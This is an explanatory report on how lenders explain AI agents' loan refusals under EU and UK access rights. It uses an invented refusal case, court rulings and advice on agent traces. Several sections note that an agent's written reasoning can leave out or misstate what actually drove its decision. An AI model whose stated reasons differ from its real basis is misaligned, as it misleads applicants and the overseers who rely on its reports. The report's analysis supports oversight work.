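# Automatic summaries of AI agents' decisions for people who ask how they were decided about

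## Access requests, AI agents and the steps between a decision and its explanation

Automatic summaries of AI agents' decisions are plain-language explanations for people affected by those decisions, such as someone refused a loan. Software writes them from the agent's records. Organisations produce these summaries because people in the European Union and the United Kingdom can demand to know how an organisation used their data, and because the records are usually too long and technical for those people to read. A summary can be short, clear and polite and still give the wrong reason. There are several steps between the decision and the letter that explains it, and information can be lost or changed at each one.

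### The request

An access request is a person's legal demand to see the data an organisation holds about them and to learn how it used that data. In the European Union, the right to make one comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The person the data are about is called the data subject, and the organisation that must answer is called the controller. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes controllers in *The Right of Access* as "those who decide how and why data are processed", where processing means any use of the data.

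Access requests are meant to let people check that an organisation uses their data lawfully and that the data are accurate, according to *Right of access* (2025), a leaflet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. An answer has three parts: confirmation that the organisation holds data about the person, the data themselves, and information about how they are used. The person doesn't have to justify the request or follow a set format. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and the first copy is free. The EDPB adds that people should get their actual data, not merely a summary. A plain-language explanation can therefore supplement the copy but not replace it.

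Someone whom a lender has refused knows the outcome but has nothing to act on, such as a mistake to correct, a judgement to dispute or a circumstance to change before applying again. In its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), Consumer Reports asked 4,073 American adults to imagine that a lender had used AI to deny them a loan, and to pick the kinds of information they would want. The most common choice, at 63%, was a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered, while 49% wanted a more specific reason, such as "three late payments", and 48% wanted advice on what to do differently next time. Only 5% wanted just the decision.

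The answers changed little when the respondents imagined that people had made the decision without AI (61%, 50%, 50% and 6%). The wish for reasons seems to come from the refusal rather than from a particular suspicion of machines, though these were answers about an imaginary loan. The most popular item is also harder to supply for an AI agent's decision. A traditional credit scorecard assigns points to each fact about an applicant, so a lender can read the weight of each factor from it, but an AI agent has no such scorecard.

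### An invented loan refusal

In a fictional case, a woman applies to a lender for a €6,000 loan. The lender's AI agent refuses, and no employee looks at the application before the refusal goes out. She earns €2,900 net a month, and her employment contract has five months left to run. Her credit file, the history of debts and payments that lenders consult, shows a €180 phone debt from 2021, which she has since settled. She writes to the lender to ask why it refused her.

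She is the data subject and the lender is the controller. It would remain responsible even if it had bought the agent from somebody else: the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, holds that organisations answer for the data protection compliance of the agentic AI they develop, deploy or build into their systems. (The same regulator lists the division of roles along the supply chain as one of the new difficulties with agents, so real cases can be less tidy than this one.)

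An AI agent could plausibly refuse a small consumer loan on its own. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's larger banks, reported after 13 workshops that people still make credit decisions with support from AI models, except for small retail loans, which banks sometimes automate. That finding concerns AI models in general. PYMNTS's trade report *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents that carry out document review, credit scoring and risk assessment on their own, but it relies heavily on one vendor's account of its product. Neither source establishes how common it is for an agent to refuse a loan alone.

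A cautious lender might hold the applicant's short contract and old debt against her, and her income might have seemed too low for the sum. She wants to know which of these was a deciding factor, meaning a fact about her that, had it been different, would have changed the decision or at least made it much less likely.

### What an agent does

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads information, calls tools and acts until a task is done. The model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that gives the model its input and carries out the actions specified in its output.

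In the loan case, the run might go as follows. The lender's software combines standing instructions (the lending policy, the available tools, the form the decision should take) and the woman's application into a first input. The model then writes out its reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which it might compare her income with the monthly repayment and conclude that it needs her credit file. It cannot fetch the file itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, here the applicant's identity. The surrounding software queries the credit database and adds the result to the input. The model runs again on the longer input, writes more reasoning, perhaps calls a calculator or a document checker, and reads the results. Eventually it produces a decision instead of another tool call, and the software sends the refusal.

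Nobody fixes an AI agent's exact steps in advance, which matters a good deal when explaining its decisions. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University and former adviser to the UK regulator, gives an example in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The agent reads recent emails for context, sends one message to an outside summarising service and a phrase to a translation service, notices an attached hospital note that mentions diabetes, and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help with later sorting. It has made a health inference that the user did not ask for. To explain this afterwards, a controller would need a record of the data the agent used rather than a list of the data it was supposed to use.

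Older methods of explanation don't suit AI agents well. Researchers designed most of them for models that take a fixed set of inputs and make one prediction, as Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues point out in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026). Mahale (2026) explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a step an agent takes may have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent does in a later step. Suppose the agent finds the phone debt and gives it no weight in itself, but finding it leads the agent to check the end date of the employment contract, which it would otherwise have skipped. The debt caused the refusal in the sense that without it the agent would never have looked at the contract. A letter that mentioned only the contract would leave this out, while mentioning only the debt would wrongly suggest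 that the debt itself counted against the person.

A model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so two runs on the same application can go through different steps and, in a close case, may end in different decisions. The definition of a deciding factor therefore has to include facts that only make a decision more or less likely.

### From the computation to the reader

Between the refusal and the applicant's grasp of it there is a chain of five links.

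1. The computation is the arithmetic inside the model, over all the turns of the loop, that led from the inputs to the refusal. It can go wrong in its own right, for example by treating the settled phone debt as unpaid. A good explanation of a bad decision is one in which the mistake is visible.

2. The written reasoning is text that the model produces along the way. It looks like a transcript of the computation but is really one of its products, and it can omit something that influenced the outcome or include something that did not.

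3. The trace is the stored record of the run: inputs, tool calls, tool results, written reasoning and output. Navaie's article for the IAPP calls for a durable, searchable record of this sort, so that answering an access request no longer resembles archaeology. What the trace holds depends on what somebody arranged to store. If the lender keeps the decision but not the version of the credit file that the agent read, no later reader can recover it from the trace.

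4. The access summary is the plain-language explanation that the controller sends to the data subject. Software or a person writes it from the trace, and either can drop a fact, add one or alter one. "Unpaid phone debt" for a debt that the trace shows as settled would be an error of this kind.

5. The reader's understanding is what the applicant takes from the text. She may read an accurate sentence about her contract and conclude, wrongly, that a higher salary would have got her the loan.

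The lender cannot simply skip the fourth link and send her the trace. When Vineis and colleagues ran experiments with agents that answered research questions, a trace plus the instructions for summarising it could exceed 250,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. The written reasoning alone would be shorter, but Vineis and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that disclosed chains of thought can create an illusion of explainability, in which the reader mistakes text that resembles thinking for the cause of the decision.

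Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what mattered to the decision. A complete trace of that reasoning and an accurate summary of the trace will then share the omission, so comparing the two will not reveal it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, take up an older argument by the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that even an accurate explanation is of no use to someone who cannot act on it, for example by challenging the decision or getting an error fixed. The type of explanation also affected how well people could judge credit decisions in an experiment by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA.

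### Record fidelity and faithfulness

People call an explanation "accurate" in two senses that are easy to run together. Record fidelity is agreement between an access summary and the trace. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the computation that produced the decision. Take this sentence from a possible reply to the applicant:

> We refused your application because your employment contract ends in five months.

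Suppose the agent's written reasoning gives the short contract as the ground for refusal. The sentence then has record fidelity, because anyone with the trace can find the passage behind it. Suppose also that the agent would have refused the applicant even if she had a permanent contract, and would have approved the loan if the phone debt had not been in her file. Then the sentence is not faithful, even though nobody at the lender has lied and the summarising software has copied correctly. The applicant waits until she has a permanent job, applies again, and is refused a second time.

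The opposite can also happen. Under the same assumptions, a reply that gave the phone debt as the reason would identify the real deciding factor, but a reviewer who compared it with the written reasoning would find no support for that reason and might well remove it.

The literature does not keep the two words apart, so readers need to check what each author compares an explanation with. Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it matches the trace, which is record fidelity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, uses faithfulness to mean accuracy about the model's reasoning process. It distinguishes this from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. Of these qualities, the applicant can assess only plausibility from the letter alone.

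Record fidelity is fairly easy to check in principle, because both texts are there to compare, but faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, because nobody can read the computation itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. In the loan case, a faithful reply should help its reader guess what the agent would do with the same application if the applicant had a permanent contract. On the suppositions above, the sentence about the contract would make that guess worse.

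Other criteria exist, and they can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and then show that established tests of it can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are simple enough to work through. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its decision on the full input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of facts that the explanation names. Sufficiency keeps only the named facts and measures how far the probability falls:

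$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A small fall is good, since the named facts were enough by themselves. Comprehensiveness removes the named facts and keeps the rest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

Here a large fall is good, since the decision depended on what the explanation named.

A different applicant might have a large unpaid debt and no job, either of which would be enough for a refusal. The model might give refusal a probability of 0.95 when given the full file, 0.94 when given only the debt, and 0.93 when given everything except the debt. An explanation that names only the debt then scores 0.01 on sufficiency, which is excellent, and 0.02 on comprehensiveness, which is very poor. Both scores are correct, because the debt was enough for a refusal but the refusal did not depend on it. By the definition given earlier, neither the debt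 nor the missing job is a deciding factor for this applicant, although together they clearly decided the case.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from disagreements like this that faithfulness is a real requirement but is incompletely specified. Anyone testing an explanation has to decide which claims to treat it as making, and justify that decision by the notice's purpose, its form and the rules governing its content.

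## What the law requires the explanation to say

For a refused borrower in the European Union, the rules on what an explanation must say start with the GDPR. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who makes an access request can find out whether the organisation used automated decision-making and, if it did, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its significance and expected consequences for them. Article 12(1) requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, in clear and plain language.

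Article 22 defines the decisions in question as those based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them about as seriously. It gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. A controller may still make them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

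Lawyers argued for years about whether "the logic involved" in the GDPR meant the reasons for one person's result or only a general description of the system. The GDPR expressly mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. The EU's highest court settled most of the argument in February 2025.

### A very good credit score and a refusal

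The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract at €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating it. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected the rest. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the information she had been given did not let her understand how the score had come about. The company sent her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling,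 decided that the company had done enough. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed her to have very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

So the official explanation CK received described a calculation that apparently was not the one behind her refusal, which made it unfaithful in the sense used in the previous section. She could tell something was wrong only because a very good score is inconsistent with a refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score with the wrong reasons, she would have had little cause to doubt it.

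The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data were given the same value. So that she could check this information, the company should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much.

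### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice began by comparing the wording of Article 15(1)(h) in different languages. The word for "meaningful" means roughly "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court's central conclusion from this comparison was that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

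The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people use the safeguards in Article 22, by giving their point of view and contesting the decision, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned, which ended the theory that a general description of the system is enough.

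The word "actually" matters for AI agents because an agent may do more than its policy describes. A lender's policy might tell its agent to compare income with repayments and check the credit file. If the agent also looked up the end date of the applicant's employment contract, and that led to the refusal, a summary of the policy would describe the procedure the lender intended instead of the one the agent followed.

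The Court ruled out two easy ways of answering. A controller can't just hand over a complex mathematical formula, and it can't just describe every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. For an AI agent, the nearest thing to a description of every step is the trace, so a lender that sent our applicant the whole trace and nothing else would fail for the same reason. (Whether she can obtain parts of the trace as a copy of her own data is a separate matter.)

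The Court also held that a system's complexity does not relieve a controller, here the lender, of the duty to explain, and that the explanation must at least let the person understand which of their personal data went into the decision. Under these rulings, somebody has to select the facts that go into the letter, because the trace is too long and the policy is too general.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to naming the deciding factors. The Court offered it only as something the Vienna court "could" accept, so a controller may find some other way to be clear.

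Our applicant might receive this reply:

> Our system assessed your application using information about your income, employment and credit history, to which it gave equal weight.

The Austrian court's 2019 ruling went against an explanation of much this kind. She can't tell from it what was wrong with her application, or what to dispute. A second version does better:

> Our system used the income you stated (€2,900 net a month), the end date of your employment contract and a settled phone debt in your credit file. It refused the loan because your contract ends in five months. With a permanent contract, you would have got the loan.

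The second letter is short, identifies the data, and ends with a sentence that follows the Court's suggestion. That sentence is also the most likely to be false, and to check it, the lender would have to run the agent again with the contract changed. If the phone debt decided the outcome, as supposed earlier, the letter would meet all the requirements of style but would not describe the principles actually applied.

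The judgment did not concern language models and does not settle whether a lender does enough by honestly reporting the reasons in the agent's written reasoning. Perhaps that is enough, since the Court may have had in mind a scoring procedure that a company can write down, whereas nobody can read the computation inside a language model. But the Court's wording fits faithfulness better than record fidelity, and so does its treatment of CK's contradictory score.

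### What the Court made of the contradiction

The Court of Justice distinguished two possible faults in the information CK had received. One was that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had never given her the profile it produced for the phone operator. If so, the remedy is access to that profile, because data that a controller generates about a person are also personal data. The other was that nobody had explained why the "actual" profiling and the equal weighting gave such different results. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) covers an explanation of that difference. If the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, the company had to explain the procedure and principles behind the result of the actual profiling.

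A controller therefore does not meet its duty by clearly explaining a calculation other than the one it used. This is the strongest legal support for the view that an access summary must be accurate about the decision as well as readable. It also means that when two accounts of the same decision differ, the controller needs to explain why. If a lender's letter gave the contract as the reason and its complaints department later gave the phone debt, the lender could expect to be asked about the difference.

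The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to determine whether the decision was really based on it. Otherwise, it feared, any controller could send incorrect information and the right would be worthless. The Court of Justice combined this with two other questions, recast them as a single question, whether people can demand an "exhaustive explanation", and answered with the standard described above. Its answer does not address whether the person must be able to verify the explanation.

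The Court did note that people can check whether the personal data behind a decision are correct, but that right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h). Our applicant can therefore insist on seeing whether the lender's file shows her phone debt as settled. The judgment gives her no equivalent way to check that her contract, rather than the debt, led to the refusal.

I think a controller would be too quick to read the judgment's silence on the Vienna court's request for verifiability as a refusal. The judgment requires an explanation of the principles "actually" applied, and data protection authorities can check that explanation because they can demand all the information they need from a controller. If the controller withholds something as a trade secret or as other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the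 person may see. An authority could therefore test the lender's explanation against the evidence, but an applicant with only the letter could not.

### When an agent's refusal counts as solely automated

All of this applies only if the refusal is a decision "based solely on automated processing". The invented loan refusal clearly qualifies because no employee took part. Recital 71 also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects someone.

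Real cases are often harder, because many lenders involve a person in the process. The leading judgment is *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), which the same court gave in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that someone will repay and sends the figure to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied a number.

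If that argument had succeeded, the applicant could not have got an explanation of the score from either company. The lender made the decision but didn't know how the score was calculated, while SCHUFA knew but said it had decided nothing. The Court avoided this outcome by treating the score itself as the automated decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases.

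Suppose the lender's agent only recommends a refusal, and an employee confirms it with a click. If employees follow the recommendation almost every time, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the recommendation is already the decision. This goes beyond the judgment, which concerned two separate companies, but it would be strange if a lender could avoid the duty by adding a confirmation step. If the employee reads the file, has the authority to overrule the agent and sometimes does so, the decision probably falls outside Article 22. The applicant could still obtain her data, but she would have a weaker claim to information about the logic, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees it "at least" for solely automated decisions and leaves other cases unclear.

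In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions that Uber had to explain.

### What regulators and courts have punished

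The Uber and Ola cases also concerned the content of explanations. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind its automated deductions from drivers' earnings and the role each criterion played, so that drivers could understand the decisions and check that Ola had used their data correctly and lawfully. Nothing in the Court of Justice's later judgment comes as close to a right of verification. The appeal court extended the duty to explain to more of the two companies' systems and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to leave drivers without an explanation. In October 2023, the District Court held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties because it still had not adequately explained some of the deactivations.

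In 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 over rejected credit card applications. The company had used algorithms, with no human involvement, to reject several customers who had good credit standing, and it did not give them adequate reasons when they asked why.

In all of these cases, people knew they had received too little information. A customer who gets no reason, or a vague one, has an obvious complaint, but someone given a specific, wrong reason may not, so the enforcement record is weak evidence of how often explanations are untrue. CK's case did involve an apparently untrue explanation, but it reached the courts because the company had told her too little, and the contradiction was discovered during the case.

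### Other laws that give a right to an explanation

Several newer laws overlap with the GDPR. They differ mainly in how much automation they require before the right arises.

| Law | When it covers a loan refusal | What the person can obtain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Applicable |
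| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review | Applicable since 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision relies on the output of a listed high-risk AI system and has a serious adverse effect | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Probably applicable since 2 August 2026 |
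| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision is significant and has no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | Applicable |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | The technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | A plain-language account of the logic and of how the business used the output | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

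The Consumer Credit Directive may be the most useful of these to a refused borrower. Its Article 18(8) applies where the assessment *involves* automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the agent's work. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Because this is a directive, she would rely on her own country's version, and the details may vary. The directive has no equivalent of "actually applied", but an explanation that misstated the processing's effects on the decision would hardly meet the requirement to explain them.

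Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also applies when a person makes the final decision. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, although the EU postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules when it amended the Act in July. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the postponed provisions that FPF lists.

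Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, are on hold. A lender could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right has no effect until then. But Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists. Lawmakers also chose particular sections of the Act to postpone, and could have included Article 86. The argument that Article 86 applies now looks stronger, but a court might not accept it.

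This makes little difference to the woman in the loan example, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR provides it for solely automated refusals. It would matter more to someone whose application an employee had rejected after reading an agent's assessment.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They let organisations automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health information. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a *meaningful* part in it, a test similar to the Amsterdam court's. People keep their right of access, but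 only to what a reasonable and proportionate search finds. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it, so the words "actually applied" have less authority there.

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology. If a person asks, a business must explain in plain language the logic the technology used to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output to reach its decision. The rules cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the federal law on financial privacy, which includes much of a lender's data. An older rule in federal credit law requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons.

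### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text.

The Council of the EU had expected to agree on the changes to the GDPR in June 2026, but took them off its agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech association AAVIT. It announced its agreement on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, and Parliament's position should follow in February 2027. Until the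 two institutions agree, the current GDPR applies unchanged.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, is the fullest guide to the Council's thinking on access requests, though the wording may have changed before the October agreement. The draft does not separately amend Article 15, so the right to meaningful information about the logic involved would remain as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

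The draft changes Article 12(5), which lets controllers charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission had wanted this to cover people who use the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which could have included refused borrowers, since they mostly want a loan. In the June draft, the test is instead whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as when a person makes a request and offers to withdraw it in return for some benefit. Repeated requests are not automatically excessive. Under this version, a lender would have little basis for charging or refusing a borrower who simply wants to know why she was turned down.

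The Commission had proposed to turn the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. The Council's negotiators seem to have dropped that idea early. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the proposal's apparent removal from the first Council draft, and the recital in the June draft again describes a right. But the same recital would settle a dispute in favour of lenders by letting a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. More lenders could then lawfully let an agent refuse small loans without human involvement, and more refusals would carry the duty to explain.

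Parliament could still bring back parts of the Commission's text, including its wording on access requests. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, used access requests to defend their rights at work. Under the Commission's wording, a company like Uber could try to argue that defending those rights is a purpose "other than the protection of their data" and refuse to answer.

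## What an agent run leaves on record and who may see it

A lender can explain the procedure it actually applied only if it kept a record. For an AI agent, that record is the trace. Its contents depend on choices the lender makes long before any applicant complains, such as what its software stores and whose model it uses. The law on access determines how much of the trace the applicant can see.

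### What a usable trace holds

Researchers who build auditing tools for agents largely agree on what to store, although several of them work with agents that write software rather than agents that lend money. Applied to a loan refusal, their advice comes to roughly this:

| Record | What the lender can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model decided, and so which one to test if the applicant disputes the result |
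| Instructions, including the lending policy as it stood that day | Whether the agent followed the policy or departed from it |
| Retrieved data, in the version the agent read | Whether the agent worked from a mistake, such as a settled debt marked as unpaid |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agent looked up and did, and what it never checked |
| Written reasoning | What the agent wrote about the facts before it decided |
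| Subagents' records | How another agent arrived at a finding that this one relied on |
| Output | Whether the letter reports the decision the agent made |
| Human action | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal, and how closely |

A lender usually rents a model by name, and the provider may change what runs under that name. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore stores both the model identifier that the user requested and the one that the provider reports. It also saves the complete input before each call to the model, so a researcher can look up what the agent received at that step. In a loan case, the saved input would show whether the model received the whole credit file or a version that the software had cut short.

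*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow a set procedure, needs only the tool's name, the arguments and the result for each tool call. With those, a reviewer can confirm that the agent read the credit file before it refused. Repeating the check on the same record gives the same answer, even if the agent might behave differently on another run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends recording more, including where each argument came from and which later steps used the result. That would help with the phone debt by showing that it was part of the input to the next step, though software can't record whether the model gave it any weight.

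A trace should also store a tool's output separately from the model's interpretation of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this separation and counts any statement the model makes about a tool's response as an interpretation. "The contract ends on 30 April" is a tool result that anyone can check against the contract, while "her income is not secure" is an interpretation. If the lender kept only the interpretation, it could not tell a harsh judgement from a misread date. The same work distinguishes both from a rationale that the model gives afterwards when asked.

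The main agent can hand parts of its job to other agents, called subagents. A subagent might examine the credit file and return "elevated risk". If the lender stores nothing else from that subagent, those two words appear in the main trace as if they were a fact. Darapaneni and colleagues call for a chain of entries from the source data to the effects of the action, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

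The record of human action also matters legally, because a refusal that somebody properly reviewed may fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions. A log entry that reads "approved" doesn't show whether the review was proper, but a log of an employee approving 40 refusals in two minutes, without opening a file, is strong evidence that it wasn't.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that the record distinguish evidence that a policy withholds from evidence that the system never captured. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds no reasoning in the record can't tell whether to ask for it.

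### The trace of the loan refusal

The invented lender's trace is short:

| Step | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run details | 30 November 2026, 10:02. Requested and reported model match. Lending policy version 12. No subagents. |
| 2 | Input | Application for €6,000 over 36 months. Stated income €2,900 net a month. |
| 3 | Tool call and result | Read document "payslip": net pay €2,900. |
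| 4 | Tool call and result | Read document "employment contract": fixed term, ends 30 April 2027. |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Fetch credit file: one entry, phone debt of €180 from 2021, settled. |
| 6 | Written reasoning | "Repayments affordable on current pay. Contract ends in five months. Income not secure for the loan term." |
| 7 | Output | Refuse. |
| 8 | Human action | None. |

Someone who reads this trace can rule out several mistakes. The agent had the right income and the right end date, and the credit file correctly showed the debt as settled. The trace contains no message to the applicant, or to the employer to ask whether it would renew the contract, so the agent contacted nobody. This last conclusion holds only if the lender's software logged every tool call, rather than a sample or only the calls that succeeded.

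The trace doesn't establish whether the phone debt affected the decision. The agent read about the debt in step 5, but step 6 doesn't mention it. More logging wouldn't settle this, because testing whether written reasoning reflects the computation requires experiments.

### Why the lender may not hold the reasoning

The invented lender can read step 6 because it uses a model that returns its reasoning in full. Many real lenders could not. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can ask for a provider summary, which a different model writes, but on the newest Claude models this is off by default. Each response also includes the full reasoning, encrypted so that only Anthropic can read it. The developer sends it back unchanged with the next request so that the model can continue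 its reasoning.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does much the same. It doesn't expose the raw reasoning, and it supplies summaries only to developers who ask for them, some of whom must first verify their organisation. Its guide mentions "summarizers" with different levels of detail, but the section on summaries doesn't identify the model they use. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement, with summaries off by default and an encrypted version of the model's internal reasoning. It doesn't name the summarising model either.

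Anthropic says its summaries are meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI discards stored reasoning when a developer switches to another family of models, and lists this as a safeguard against distillation (training one model on another's output). These practices leave borrowers somewhat worse off, though the reasons for them have nothing to do with borrowers. A lender that keeps the default settings will have no readable reasoning in its traces. It must choose the setting when it sends the request to the model, so it can't wait until an applicant complains.

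Developers can't depend on getting the model's reasoning by asking for it in the ordinary response. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse, and tells developers to read the summaries of the reasoning instead. A lender can still require its agent to give reasons with each decision, but those reasons are the agent's own account of how it decided.

The resulting blanks have different causes. In Anthropic's format, an empty reasoning block means the model reasoned and the provider left out the text. If there is no block, the model may have treated the request as simple enough to answer directly. Another type of block marks reasoning that Anthropic has withheld for safety. A lender can tell these cases apart later only if it stores the whole response rather than just the readable text. OpenAI's summaries have also gone missing for less deliberate reasons. In *O3 model in API often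 omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on its developer forum, a reply apparently from staff calls the omission "known and expected" for the older model o3, particularly when a request includes tools. The reply suggests leaving the tools out, which an agent can't do.

Even a summary that does arrive may not be a summary of reasoning. Some Claude models write progress updates between tool calls to tell anyone watching what they have found and will do next. When a developer turns summaries on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning and look the same, so "Income not secure for the loan term" could be either. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of errors in chains of thought, seems to have made a related mistake. It lists Claude Opus 4 among the models that return raw reasoning, but AWS, the Amazon cloud service that resells Claude, states in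 *Differences in thinking across model versions* that the Claude 4 models return a summary. The mistake is easy to make because the summary arrives in a field called "thinking".

### How much a provider summary loses

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no figure for this, and neither do OpenAI or Google in their pages on summaries. A lender can estimate how much text is missing, because providers charge for the full reasoning. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens about an application and the lender received 80, 96% of the text is missing. But the lender still doesn't know whether the missing part mentioned the phone debt. A summariser given the reasoning in step 6 might keep the phrase about insecure income, or write "weighed affordability and job stability", which is true but gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

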